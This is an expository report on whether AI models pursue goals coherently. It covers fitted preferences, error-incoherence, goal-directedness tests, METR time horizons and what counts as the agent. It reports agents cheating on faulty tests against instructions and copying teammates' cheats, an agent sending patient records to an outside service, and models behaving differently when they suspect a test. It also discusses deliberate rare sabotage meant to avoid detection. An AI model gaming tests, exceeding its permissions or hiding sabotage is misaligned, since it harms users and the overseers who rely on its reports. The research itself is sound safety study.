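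The models showed some preferences that developers probably wouldn't have chosen. They picked the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as alphabetising words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers estimate that the models would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of the time. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, because the aims of training don't easily explain them. But they had no base models for comparison, and the models may have picked up their preference about tedious tasks from the many people who have written about how boring it is to alphabetise things.

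The preferences a model shows in one kind of test don't always carry over to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models seemed to care more about other people and the environment when asked about their preferences than when playing games that set those concerns against their own payoff.

The most direct test of whether the rankings motivate models gave a negative result. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models, and the fit predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other AI models judged the entries without knowing which outcome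 a win would fund. For comparison, the researchers also tried other changes to the instructions.

| Change to the instructions | How often judges preferred the resulting work |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| A strong appeal for effort, compared with none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause, compared with no cause | 40.5% |

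The models wrote better when asked to try harder, so they were capable of better work. What the sponsor would fund also had some effect, since their writing got worse when the cause was harmful. But they did not try harder for outcomes they ranked highly than for outcomes they ranked low. This counts against treating a fitted utility function as a set of goals, since an agent that wants an outcome should take an easy opportunity to make it more likely.

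Still, many of the incentives involved saving people of one country or religion rather than another. Developers would want a model to work equally hard for either group, and the model might want that too, even if a forced choice brings out a slight bias. Other work that Zhou and Ackerman discuss found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. A better incentive might be one of the creative tasks that models choose when they can. If a model sorted a long list of words more carefully when a chance to write metaphors depended on it, that would be better evidence that it wanted to write them.

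## Whether models pursue goals consistently when they act

A model may work steadily at a task even if it doesn't write a better essay to bring about an outcome it ranks highly. For example, a coding assistant could keep revising code until a failing test passes without having a lasting interest in anything. The forecast from decision theory depends on this persistence, because an AI that keeps losing track of its goal is unlikely to disempower anyone, whatever the goal is.

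In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, an idea he called the hot mess theory. Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, tested it on language models. They wanted to know how much of a model's error comes from consistently doing the wrong thing and how much from doing different things on different attempts.

### Different ways to get a question wrong

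Their measure is error-incoherence, the variance in a model's answers divided by its total error. Suppose a question has four options, A to D, and A is correct. We write each answer as a row of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so the correct row is (1, 0, 0, 0). The error of an attempt is the squared distance between its row and the correct row, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. The total error is the average over all attempts. Squared bias is the squared distance between the correct row and the model's average row, and variance is the total error minus squared bias.

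| What the model answers | Average row | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C and D equally often | (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| A half the time, otherwise B | (½, ½, 0, 0) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The model that spreads its answers over B, C and D seems the most confused of the three, but its error-incoherence is only a third, because it is at least consistent in never choosing A. The model that answers A or B always makes the same mistake when it makes one, and yet it scores highest. In general, if a model is right with probability $p$ and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer, then

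$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{2p(1-p)}{2(1-p)} = p$$

The same result holds for a single software test that a coding assistant passes with probability $p$. For a job with many tests, the error-incoherence is therefore the chance that the assistant, on a fresh attempt, would pass a test chosen at random from its failures.

### More steps, more scatter

Hägele and colleagues tested three models from 2025 (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini) and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion weights. The tasks included difficult science and general knowledge questions, 500 real software problems, and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its objectives. On the science and general knowledge questions, the Anthropic and OpenAI models could give a probability for each option, so a model that was unsure did not have to guess.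 The researchers mainly used a scoring formula based on these probabilities, but squared distance gave similar results.

On every kind of task, error-incoherence was higher for questions on which models reasoned longer or took more actions. This might only mean that models are less consistent on hard questions, so the researchers also compared longer-than-median attempts with shorter ones at the same question. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, even though they were about as accurate.

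Longer reasoning may still accompany incoherence without causing it. A mistake could both lengthen a model's reasoning and make its answer less likely to match those from other attempts. When the researchers gave models a larger budget for reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which supports this reading.

Some of the safety questions were open-ended, so the researchers converted each written answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and measured how widely the lists were spread. These answers also varied more when the reasoning was longer. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time to a question about being disconnected. We would expect more agreement if it had a settled wish to stay in operation, though what a model writes about disconnection may not match what it would do.

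Averaging several answers reduces the scatter. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change. For the model that chooses A half the time and B the other half, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 0.5 to 0.05 and the error-incoherence from 0.5 to about 0.09. But the average would still lie halfway between A and B. Averaging is also of little use to an agent whose actions are hard to undo, since it can't average deleting a file with keeping it.

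### Whether larger models are steadier

In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on every group of general knowledge questions. Their error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest, although that trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues then studied the matter in a setting where they knew exactly what the goal was. They trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimiser, in effect trying to build the kind of searching network that Hubinger's team had warned training might produce by accident. The optimiser's job was to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function,

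$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{T}A(x-b)$$

where $x$ is a position given by four numbers, $b$ is the lowest point, and $A$ makes the bowl much steeper in some directions than in others. The researchers recorded 20,000 descents of 4,096 steps each. The networks learned to predict the optimiser's next step from its current position, writing the numbers out digit by digit as a language model would. In the test, each network had to follow its own predictions.

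Error-incoherence rose as the descent went on, and larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, so they learned where the bottom was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. This is good evidence that knowing a goal and pursuing it steadily are separate skills. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because these networks were trained only on correct steps and had no practice recovering from their own mistakes. Reinforcement learning gives a coding assistant a lot of that practice.

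The researchers also report a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. But this may partly reflect how much people know about each entity, since most of us have read about the conflicting aims of large companies but few have watched an ant closely enough to notice inconsistencies in its behaviour.

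They argue on theoretical grounds that only a tiny fraction of all possible systems act to optimise a fixed objective, so we should not expect a model to become one of them without considerable effort. Turner's reply to the counting of plans applies here too, since training does not pick a system at random. Developers are also making that effort, because an assistant that does not stay on task is hard to sell.

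Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even when the model's answers vary less. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a larger one has an error of 0.10, of which 0.08 is variance. Error-incoherence rises from 0.25 to 0.8 because consistent error falls from 0.30 to 0.02, proportionally much more than variance does.

### What a study of errors leaves out

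We can calculate bias only if we know the right answer. We can know it for a science question or a set of tests, but not for an instruction such as "run this company well". Even when we know the right answer, bias need not come from a goal, as with the assistant that lacked information about how leap years work.

The measure also covers only errors, and successes may be better evidence of goal pursuit. An assistant that makes every test pass on all thirty attempts, in a different way each time, is pursuing its goal very consistently, but the measure can't show this because there are no errors to analyze.

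The most important omission for safety is a badly chosen reward. Hägele and colleagues split bias into two parts:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

Here $\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}$ is how far the model's average behaviour departs from the training objective, and $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$ is how far that objective departs from what the developers meant. They believe that $\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$ was negligible in their tasks, but it may be large in practice. Philip Torr suspected that a badly specified goal was behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. If developers want working software but reward an assistant for passing tests, it may cheat on the tests more consistently as it becomes more capable.

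The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they also worry that bias from faulty rewards ($\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$) would come to dominate as models improve and the other sources of error shrink, and they think their results make research on such rewards relatively more important. So their forecast of accidents seems to apply mainly where developers have rewarded the right thing.

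### Doing less than it could

An agent that tries hard can fail because it lacks the ability, and a very able agent can succeed with little effort. For this reason, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve. Their measure is

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

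where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the best average result that its abilities allow. A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, even if it fails.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could by choosing two of several blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading was typically off by about 10%. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of a single block, and used the results to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully in the tower task. Suppose random choices give towers averaging 15 centimetres, the simulated towers average 17, and the model's actual towers average 16.5. The model then gained 1.5 of the 2 centimetres it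 could have gained over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 0.75.

The goal in other tasks was to have two towers of nearly equal height. In the versions where the model had to stack the blocks itself, the researchers replaced a fifth of its moves with random ones and sometimes added a Wikipedia extract as a distraction. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each model 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks.

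Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, but didn't, and built a poor pair of towers.

The length of the conversation doesn't fully explain this. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers took them through the same steps one at a time within a single conversation than when the models had to manage the whole job themselves. Encouragement helped only a little. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when the researchers urged it to "really go for it" and worse ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it did much worse than its measuring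 skill allowed.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. The order was also similar when the researchers measured how readily models rebuilt a tower that kept falling, except among the Gemini models. This suggests that goal-directedness, at least with blocks, is a fairly stable trait that differs from one model to another.

It's less clear that the models were failing to pursue a goal. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, developers may have trained them to finish promptly or keep their output short, and a model that weighs accuracy against speed will measure less. Many people who had to stack blocks for a stranger would also measure each one once. If so, the models were trading one goal off against another, which is compatible with unity of purpose. A model should then take more measurements when a mistake would matter more. The effect of encouragement fits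 this, but it is only one small piece of evidence.

We also don't always want full goal-directedness. It's good for an assistant to make money for a business, but not by fraud, and an assistant that refuses to commit fraud deliberately leaves some of its abilities unused.

### A map, a plan and a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside a model as well as how it behaves, because an agent heading straight for its goal can look careless if it is mistaken about where the walls are and walks into one. The researchers used GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights OpenAI has released, and had it move one step at a time through a grid of squares and walls towards a goal square. The model could see the whole grid as text.

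The model made optimal moves 97% of the time on the smallest grids, which were seven squares wide, and 79% of the time on grids fifteen squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time.

The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still reached the goal in almost 99% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Another grid had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them, and the model picked up that key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This fault is much milder than that of the agent that collected keys and ignored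 the chests, because the model still mostly pursued the goal it had been given.

Next, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The best probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. Its estimates of the model's position and the goal's position were each off by less than two squares on average. About 58% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been the best moves on the reconstructed one. This would make sense if the model was heading for the goal using an inaccurate representation of the grid.

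The evidence for this explanation isn't strong. Often more than one move is optimal, so some of the matches would happen by chance. Taken together, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one. The researchers got a better fit by allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes it easier for any move to count as optimal.

Other probes tested whether the model's internal activity encoded plans. Before the model reasoned, they predicted its next move correctly 42% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and its next five moves 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1%. After it reasoned, they predicted the next move 66% of the time, but longer plans and the layout of the grid were harder to read. The model seems to start with a rough plan and then concentrate on the next step.

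A representational realist will also want evidence that these states cause the moves. The researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they did this in all the layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing everything the network has computed about the text of the grid is close to showing it a different grid. So we have good evidence that the network contains information about the goal and the route, but much weaker evidence than in the Othello experiment that the model uses the particular states that the probes read.

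### Persistence on long tasks

Current models can do far longer tasks than stacking five blocks or solving a small maze. The non-profit evaluator METR tracks this progress, most recently in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had earlier found that the length of the tasks models could complete doubled every four months. METR's new report adds much longer tasks and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

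METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates such figures. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

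Length in this sense is relevant to goal pursuit because METR doesn't count separate jobs, such as a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, as one long task. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what they have already tried. An assistant that kept adding a cache for speed and then removing it to fix a test would never finish.

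A rough calculation shows how much steadiness this takes. Suppose that a model has a time horizon of 27 hours, which is more than three working days. Suppose also that a task of that length requires one decision a minute, or 1,620 in all, and that each has the same independent chance $\varepsilon$ of ruining the job for good. To succeed half the time, an agent needs

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{1620} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

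which makes $\varepsilon$ about 0.0004, or one fatal mistake in every 2,300 decisions. Agents usually take fewer actions than people, so the true figure may be less demanding. It is also likely that models make many more mistakes than this but notice and repair most of them. Returning to the same outcome after a disturbance is the minimum that Dung requires of goal-directed behaviour, and a system that can do it over a task of this length has well over the minimum.

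Estimates of long time horizons are imprecise. In May 2026 METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The rate at which horizons double barely changed, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the estimate for a model were 27 hours, the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, and even 12 hours would be a long time for a person to work on one problem.

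The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people half an hour were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with length. So a model that progresses from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks may not have become much more persistent, but progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours is a real change.

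These results can be consistent with the finding that models become less consistent as they take more steps. Variance builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it, and a coding assistant that can run tests gets corrected all the time. Some of the persistence may therefore come from feedback in the task, and the same model might lose track of its goal without it.

METR's newer tests give some idea of what happens when models have less feedback to guide them. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures don't show that the models had lost sight of the goal, because poor judgement could produce equally useless work. A more informative experiment would be to give a model one of the long software tasks without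 letting it run any tests, and see whether it drifted away from the task or just made more mistakes.

### Whether rarer failures are still incoherent

By definition, a model fails about half of the tasks at its time horizon. METR reports that GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks near that horizon, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If we assume that it had an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, two thirds of its failures came from tasks that it always failed, and retrying each failed task once would have corrected only about one failure in six. Its error-incoherence, counting each task as either passed or failed, was therefore about 0.17.

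An agent that fails a task on every attempt looks consistent under a pass-or-fail score, but the score doesn't record how each attempt went wrong. The agent might give up at the same point every time, or it might produce a different broken program on each attempt.

As models improve, more of their remaining failures may be lapses on things they usually get right, and such lapses count as incoherent by definition. An assistant that passes a test 99 times in 100 has an error-incoherence of 0.99 on that test. Such rare failures may often be harmless slips. But an assistant that secretly left the same security hole in one of every hundred programs would also score 0.99, and it might be doing so on purpose. An agent that wanted to avoid detection would have good reason to misbehave rarely. To tell sabotage from slips, we would have to compare the failures and ask whether they serve a common end.

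An agent can still be pursuing a goal when it does something harmful. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, tested 21 AI agents in ordinary situations where nobody asked for anything harmful, and found that harmful actions were common across models. In one of their illustrations, an AI system summarises patient records for an overwhelmed hospital. When the staff press for speed, it sends the records to an outside service to work faster. This is a serious breach of privacy, but the system is still pursuing the task the hospital gave it, while neglecting something else the hospital cares about.

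How often the agents in the study did harm depended little on the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words, but heavily on the persona the researchers gave an agent and whether they presented the situation as real. Running the same prompt thirty times would not reveal this kind of inconsistency, because the framing would be the same every time. Models also often treat a situation as a likely test, so an agent that behaves consistently in an evaluation may still behave differently in real use.

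## Which thing would be the agent: a network, a conversation, a character or a group

Whether an agent is consistent depends on which actions count as its own. When Hägele and colleagues gave a model the same task thirty times, they treated the attempts as the work of one agent and counted disagreement between them as incoherence. But each attempt began with no memory of the others. If every conversation contains its own agent, they were measuring disagreement among thirty agents, each of which may have followed its own plan consistently.

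The phrase "the AI" is ambiguous because a model doesn't run in one place as a brain does, so the number of agents depends on what we count. Suppose a company keeps copies of a coding model's weights on 50 machines, which together are serving 1,000 conversations. Each machine switches between many conversations, and successive messages in one conversation may go to different machines. Twenty of the conversations belong to assistants working as a team on one customer's software.

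| Candidate | What it is | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The set of weights | 1 |
| Hardware instance | A machine running a copy of the weights | 50 |
| Conversation thread | The series of computations tied together by one conversation's memory | 1,000 |
| Character | The Assistant, or whoever else the model plays | 1 if the Assistant is the same everywhere, 1,000 if each conversation has its own |
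| Group | Several threads working together | 1 team of 20 |

### The case for the thread

David Chalmers chooses the thread, in the paper that introduced quasi-desires. By Congdon's account, he reaches this choice largely by elimination. Weights are only numbers and do nothing until a machine computes with them. A particular machine doesn't fit either, because it handles many people's chats at once, and a chat can move to another machine without the user noticing. Chalmers also considers a "virtual instance", a running copy of the model that several machines keep going in turn. But a company can switch models in the middle of a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same partner.

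What carries on through all these changes is the history of the conversation. Let $c_k$ be the text that a machine receives as context at step $k$, $x_k$ the user's new message and $y_k$ the reply. Whichever machine handles the next step is the successor of this one if its context is

$$c_{k+1} = c_k + x_k + y_k$$

where the plus signs mean adding text to the end. A thread is a series of such steps, each the successor of the one before. Chalmers regards this as roughly a relation of memory. Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, the notice for a talk he gave on the paper, describes the things we talk to as "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads".

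Chalmers compares them to characters in the television series *Severance*, in which some employees have one set of memories at work and another at home. Each of these employees is one person if a person is a body, but two if a person is a chain of memories and desires. Chalmers leans towards the second view, for AI as well as for people.

An experiment from November 2026 gives this view some support. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade using tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task. Some agents saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. When they moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with no teammates' work in view, 70% cheated, compared with 32%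 of agents who had seen no earlier work. In a separate experiment, a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, and the corresponding figures were 39% and 32%.

So whatever the agents had picked up mostly stayed in the thread, and a summary did not transfer it. It may have stayed only because the accepted cheat was still in the text for the model to imitate, but a thread retains anything through its text.

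Congdon doubts that threads are as unified as Chalmers needs them to be. Some chatbots send different messages to different models, and in a "mixture of experts", a common design for large models, different parts of the network handle different words. A system could even alternate between two companies' models at every word, and Congdon expects that the reply would still make sense. Congdon concludes that threads, if they exist, exist one word at a time. The example seems to me to support the opposite conclusion, because if a conversation stays coherent whichever weights supply the next word, its history must account for much of that coherence. An agent would also have to last longer than one word to complete a task such as fixing a bug.

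Another of Congdon's objections is harder to answer. A user can tell a chatbot to act as a Python interpreter and output only code. The thread continues with all its memory, but whatever the user had been talking to seems to be gone.

### Whether anything persists at all

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that people who talk to AI companions are not talking to anybody. In *AI Consciousness* (Birch, 2025), he warns that millions of people will soon credit their AI friends and partners with human-like minds. His main reason, quoted in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026), is that a conversation of ten exchanges might run on ten copies of a model in ten data centres, perhaps one in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas. Only the written record carries over from one exchange to the next. Birch compares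 the user to a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment. The doctors would still be different people even if each one received a full transcript of the earlier appointments.

The point about machines in different places is the weaker part of this argument. Chalmers points out that an online shop's basket may also run on many machines, and it is still a real basket in the sense that matters to a shopper. Keeling and Street reply to the doctor comparison that the two doctors differ in their memories and habits, whereas two running copies of one model don't. If the new doctor were an exact duplicate of the old one, memories included, it would be much less clear that the patient had lost anything. Keeling and Street concede that their reply doesn't cover conversations that pass between models of different sizes.

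A goal can persist even if Birch is right that no one does. Several doctors who share good notes can carry out one course of treatment, and we can predict what the next doctor will prescribe from the treatment's purpose. Birch's argument is about whether a user has a companion, perhaps a conscious one. Even without such a companion, a coding assistant running across ten data centres could keep trying to make the tests pass.

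### Characters as patterns in a conversation

Keeling and Street think the agent is the character, and that Birch looked for it in the wrong place. In their view, a character emerges in the exchange between user and model, as each predicts what the other will do, rather than existing inside the model. They rely on Dennett's idea that a pattern is real if it allows a more efficient description than listing every detail, and argue that we can't predict a conversation efficiently without attributing beliefs and desires to the character.

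This may prove too much, since the same could be true of any part that someone plays. Keeling and Street imagine a fantasy game, Dungeons and Dragons, in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the Queen's next move from her wish to keep order at court. But he can predict it just as well from Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her idea of what the Queen is like. The Queen therefore has no mind of her own, because the second explanation requires only the players' two minds instead of four, and it still works when someone breaks character to argue about the rules.

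A chatbot's character would likewise have no mind if someone were playing it. Keeling and Street consider whether the user could be that player, as Chuck is for Wilson, the volleyball he befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If Chuck's brother joined him and each tried to predict what Wilson wanted, nothing the ball did would make their predictions agree. But two users who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can find out by asking it.

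That difference is real, but it doesn't show that the character has a mind. Two people who disagree about when a river will flood can also wait and see, and a river has no mind. The case for the character being the agent depends on whether attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts its behavior better than any simpler description does. Keeling and Street accept that sometimes it doesn't. If a user only types "You are a pirate", the instruction is enough to predict the pirate talk that follows.

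They also deny that the network is the player, because many copies or models may contribute to one character, and the network shows little sign of its own psychology outside ordinary dialogues. The coin test by Marks and colleagues casts some doubt on this, because the Assistant's preference showed up even in the user's words. Keeling and Street allow for something similar in the game, where the Queen may share Roberta's sense of humour. So there may be a player behind the other characters, one that looks a lot like the Assistant.

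Keeling and Street think that a chatbot's character can survive a change of machinery if its memories and dispositions carry over, much as several men in turn take on the role of the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*. The character can also change gradually, as a child does in growing up. But if a user's prompt suddenly turns the Assistant into someone quite different, the old character may have ended and a new one begun. Treating the character as the agent therefore explains Congdon's Python interpreter better than treating the thread as the agent. It also means that a character the network could play, but that no conversation has brought out, is only a potential mind.

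### Food, friends and unity of purpose

Shea proposes in *Representation and Agency* that an agent's actions should not undermine one another, a condition that helps to choose between the candidates. His example is a person who wants both food and social standing. At a buffet the two conflict, because friends will think less of someone who gorges. The person could eat modestly, or eat a lot and accept their disapproval. But it would make no sense to pass up the best dishes to seem restrained and then, a few minutes later, gorge on the leftovers in front of the same friends.

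Interpretationists already require unity of purpose, because they attribute goals on the basis of a pattern in behaviour, and behaviour that constantly undoes itself has little pattern. Representational realists don't require it, so on their view a system could contain several states that each represent a goal and help to cause behaviour, and still achieve none of the goals. Shea therefore argues that realists should also require unity of purpose. He treats it as a matter of degree, since a good deal of incoherence is normal in people.

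The requirement becomes harder to meet as a system gets more sophisticated. A thermostat with one set temperature has no second goal to work against, but an assistant that weighs several wishes, invents sub-goals and plans ahead has many ways to undo with one action what it was trying to achieve with another. Choosing the best means to a goal at each moment doesn't help if the system keeps switching goals. Shea concludes that engineers who want to build agents will have to use design or training to keep the trade-offs between goals fairly stable.

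The network does badly by this standard. It may help a programmer write a spam filter in one conversation and help an advertiser get past the same filter in another. Neither conversation has any record of the other, so nothing weighs the two jobs against each other. One could still say that the network has a single goal of helping whoever asks, as an arms dealer may supply both sides in a war, but a dealer knows about both customers and could drop one if the arrangement became unprofitable.

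A conversation is a better candidate for the agent, because the model reads its earlier decisions before it makes the next one. This can help it keep its trade-offs stable, though it may not do so. If a user switches the model from the Assistant to a villain character halfway through, the second half of the conversation may undo the work of the first.

### Crowds, companies and swarms

Threads can also learn about one another's work if someone connects them. The philosopher Christian List, who helped to develop the theory of group agency, holds that some groups are agents in their own right. In an interview that Franklin and Rachman (2026) published as *Q&A*, he says that an agent must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to act on its environment in pursuit of them. He counts suitably organised companies, states and churches as agents, and calls them the first artificial agents.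 He does not count a crowd flowing through a public space, even if it moves in ways that nobody planned.

Franklin asked whether the year's incidents with swarms of AI agents were early signs of group agency. List called them scary for society and fascinating to study, and brought up the related phenomenon of pooling many judgements. In the 1990s his colleague Nicholas Miller took a class's multiple-choice exams and added an imaginary student who gave the class's most common answer to each question. This student scored much higher than the real students' average.

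Condorcet's jury theorem explains why. If each of $n$ people (an odd number) independently has a probability $p$ of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each member is right with probability $p = 0.6$, a majority vote is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. The theorem assumes that members make errors independently, but copies of one model often don't. Pooling answers also doesn't make a group an agent, since Miller's invented student didn't want to pass.

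Condorcet also discovered that a group's majority preferences can be incoherent even when each member's preferences are coherent. Suppose three assistants vote on whether to repair a program with a rewrite, a patch or a library. Their rankings, from best to worst, are rewrite, patch, library; patch, library, rewrite; and library, rewrite, patch. Each ranking is consistent, yet two of the three assistants prefer the rewrite to the patch, two prefer the patch to the library, and two prefer the library to the rewrite. The team has the same circular preferences as the incoherent assistant at the start of this report, and it would need a further procedure, such as a leader with a casting vote, to settle on a repair.

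Vaid's experiments show how strongly AI agents on a team can affect one another. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In the teams, agents could open a shared file of their teammates' code, which the software had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. All the agents had the same weights and the same rule against cheating.

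When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another case, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents take an accepted cheat as permission, and that any cheat, even a rejected one, shows them a method, since no honest program could pass the faulty test.

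To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built twelve networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents planted in the network kept quiet. On another problem no agents cheated, so the spread depends a good deal on the task.

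A network like this resembles List's crowd more than his company. Each agent was solving a problem by itself, and cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour. The swarm in The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* was also divided, with some agents cheating and others reporting it to the rest. Division alone doesn't rule out group agency, because companies have fraudsters and whistleblowers too. But a company usually has some way of deciding which of them to back. In Vaid's teams, the nearest equivalent was the automatic check, and agents gave it more weight than each other. After an honest agent's warning, 20% cheated if the cheat they had seen was unlabelled, and 82% if the check had accepted it.

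### Whose values there are to teach

Training changes the weights, whichever candidate is the agent. If the agent is a thread, it begins after training, with whatever dispositions the weights give it, and ends with the conversation. Developers would then be choosing the dispositions that many threads start with, rather than teaching any one of them. A user who convinces an assistant that deleting tests is wrong has convinced only one thread, and Vaid's result with the notes suggests that a written summary may not convince the next.

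If the agent is a character, developers have to give the Assistant good values and also keep users from replacing it with another character, because doing so removes the one the developers taught. On Keeling and Street's account, users also help create the character they talk to, which makes them partly responsible for its values. If the agent is the network, somebody must decide whether it sides with the spam filter or the advertiser, a question that doesn't arise within either conversation alone.

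Good values in every member would not guarantee good values in the group, as the three assistants' circular vote shows. Much would depend on the group's rules. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it has passed hidden tests and the team has received any warnings from honest agents. List also raises the problem of what to do when a group causes harm that we can't trace to any individual. The law can hold a company liable and take its assets, but it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for a swarm that owns nothing.

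A group's behavior still depends on its members' own dispositions. Vaid also tested Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's models, when it could see a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. The model reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so a team of such agents would have had no cheat to copy.

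## Whether teaching values presupposes an agent with goals

Developers speak of teaching values to "the AI" without saying whether they mean a network, a conversation or a character. Some critics think this way of speaking takes for granted a learner that may not exist. Much of their criticism comes down to an argument in four steps:

1. We can teach values only to something that can hold them.
2. Only a unified agent with goals can hold values.
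3. Present AI systems are not unified agents with goals.
4. So people who speak of "teaching AI values" misdescribe what developers do.

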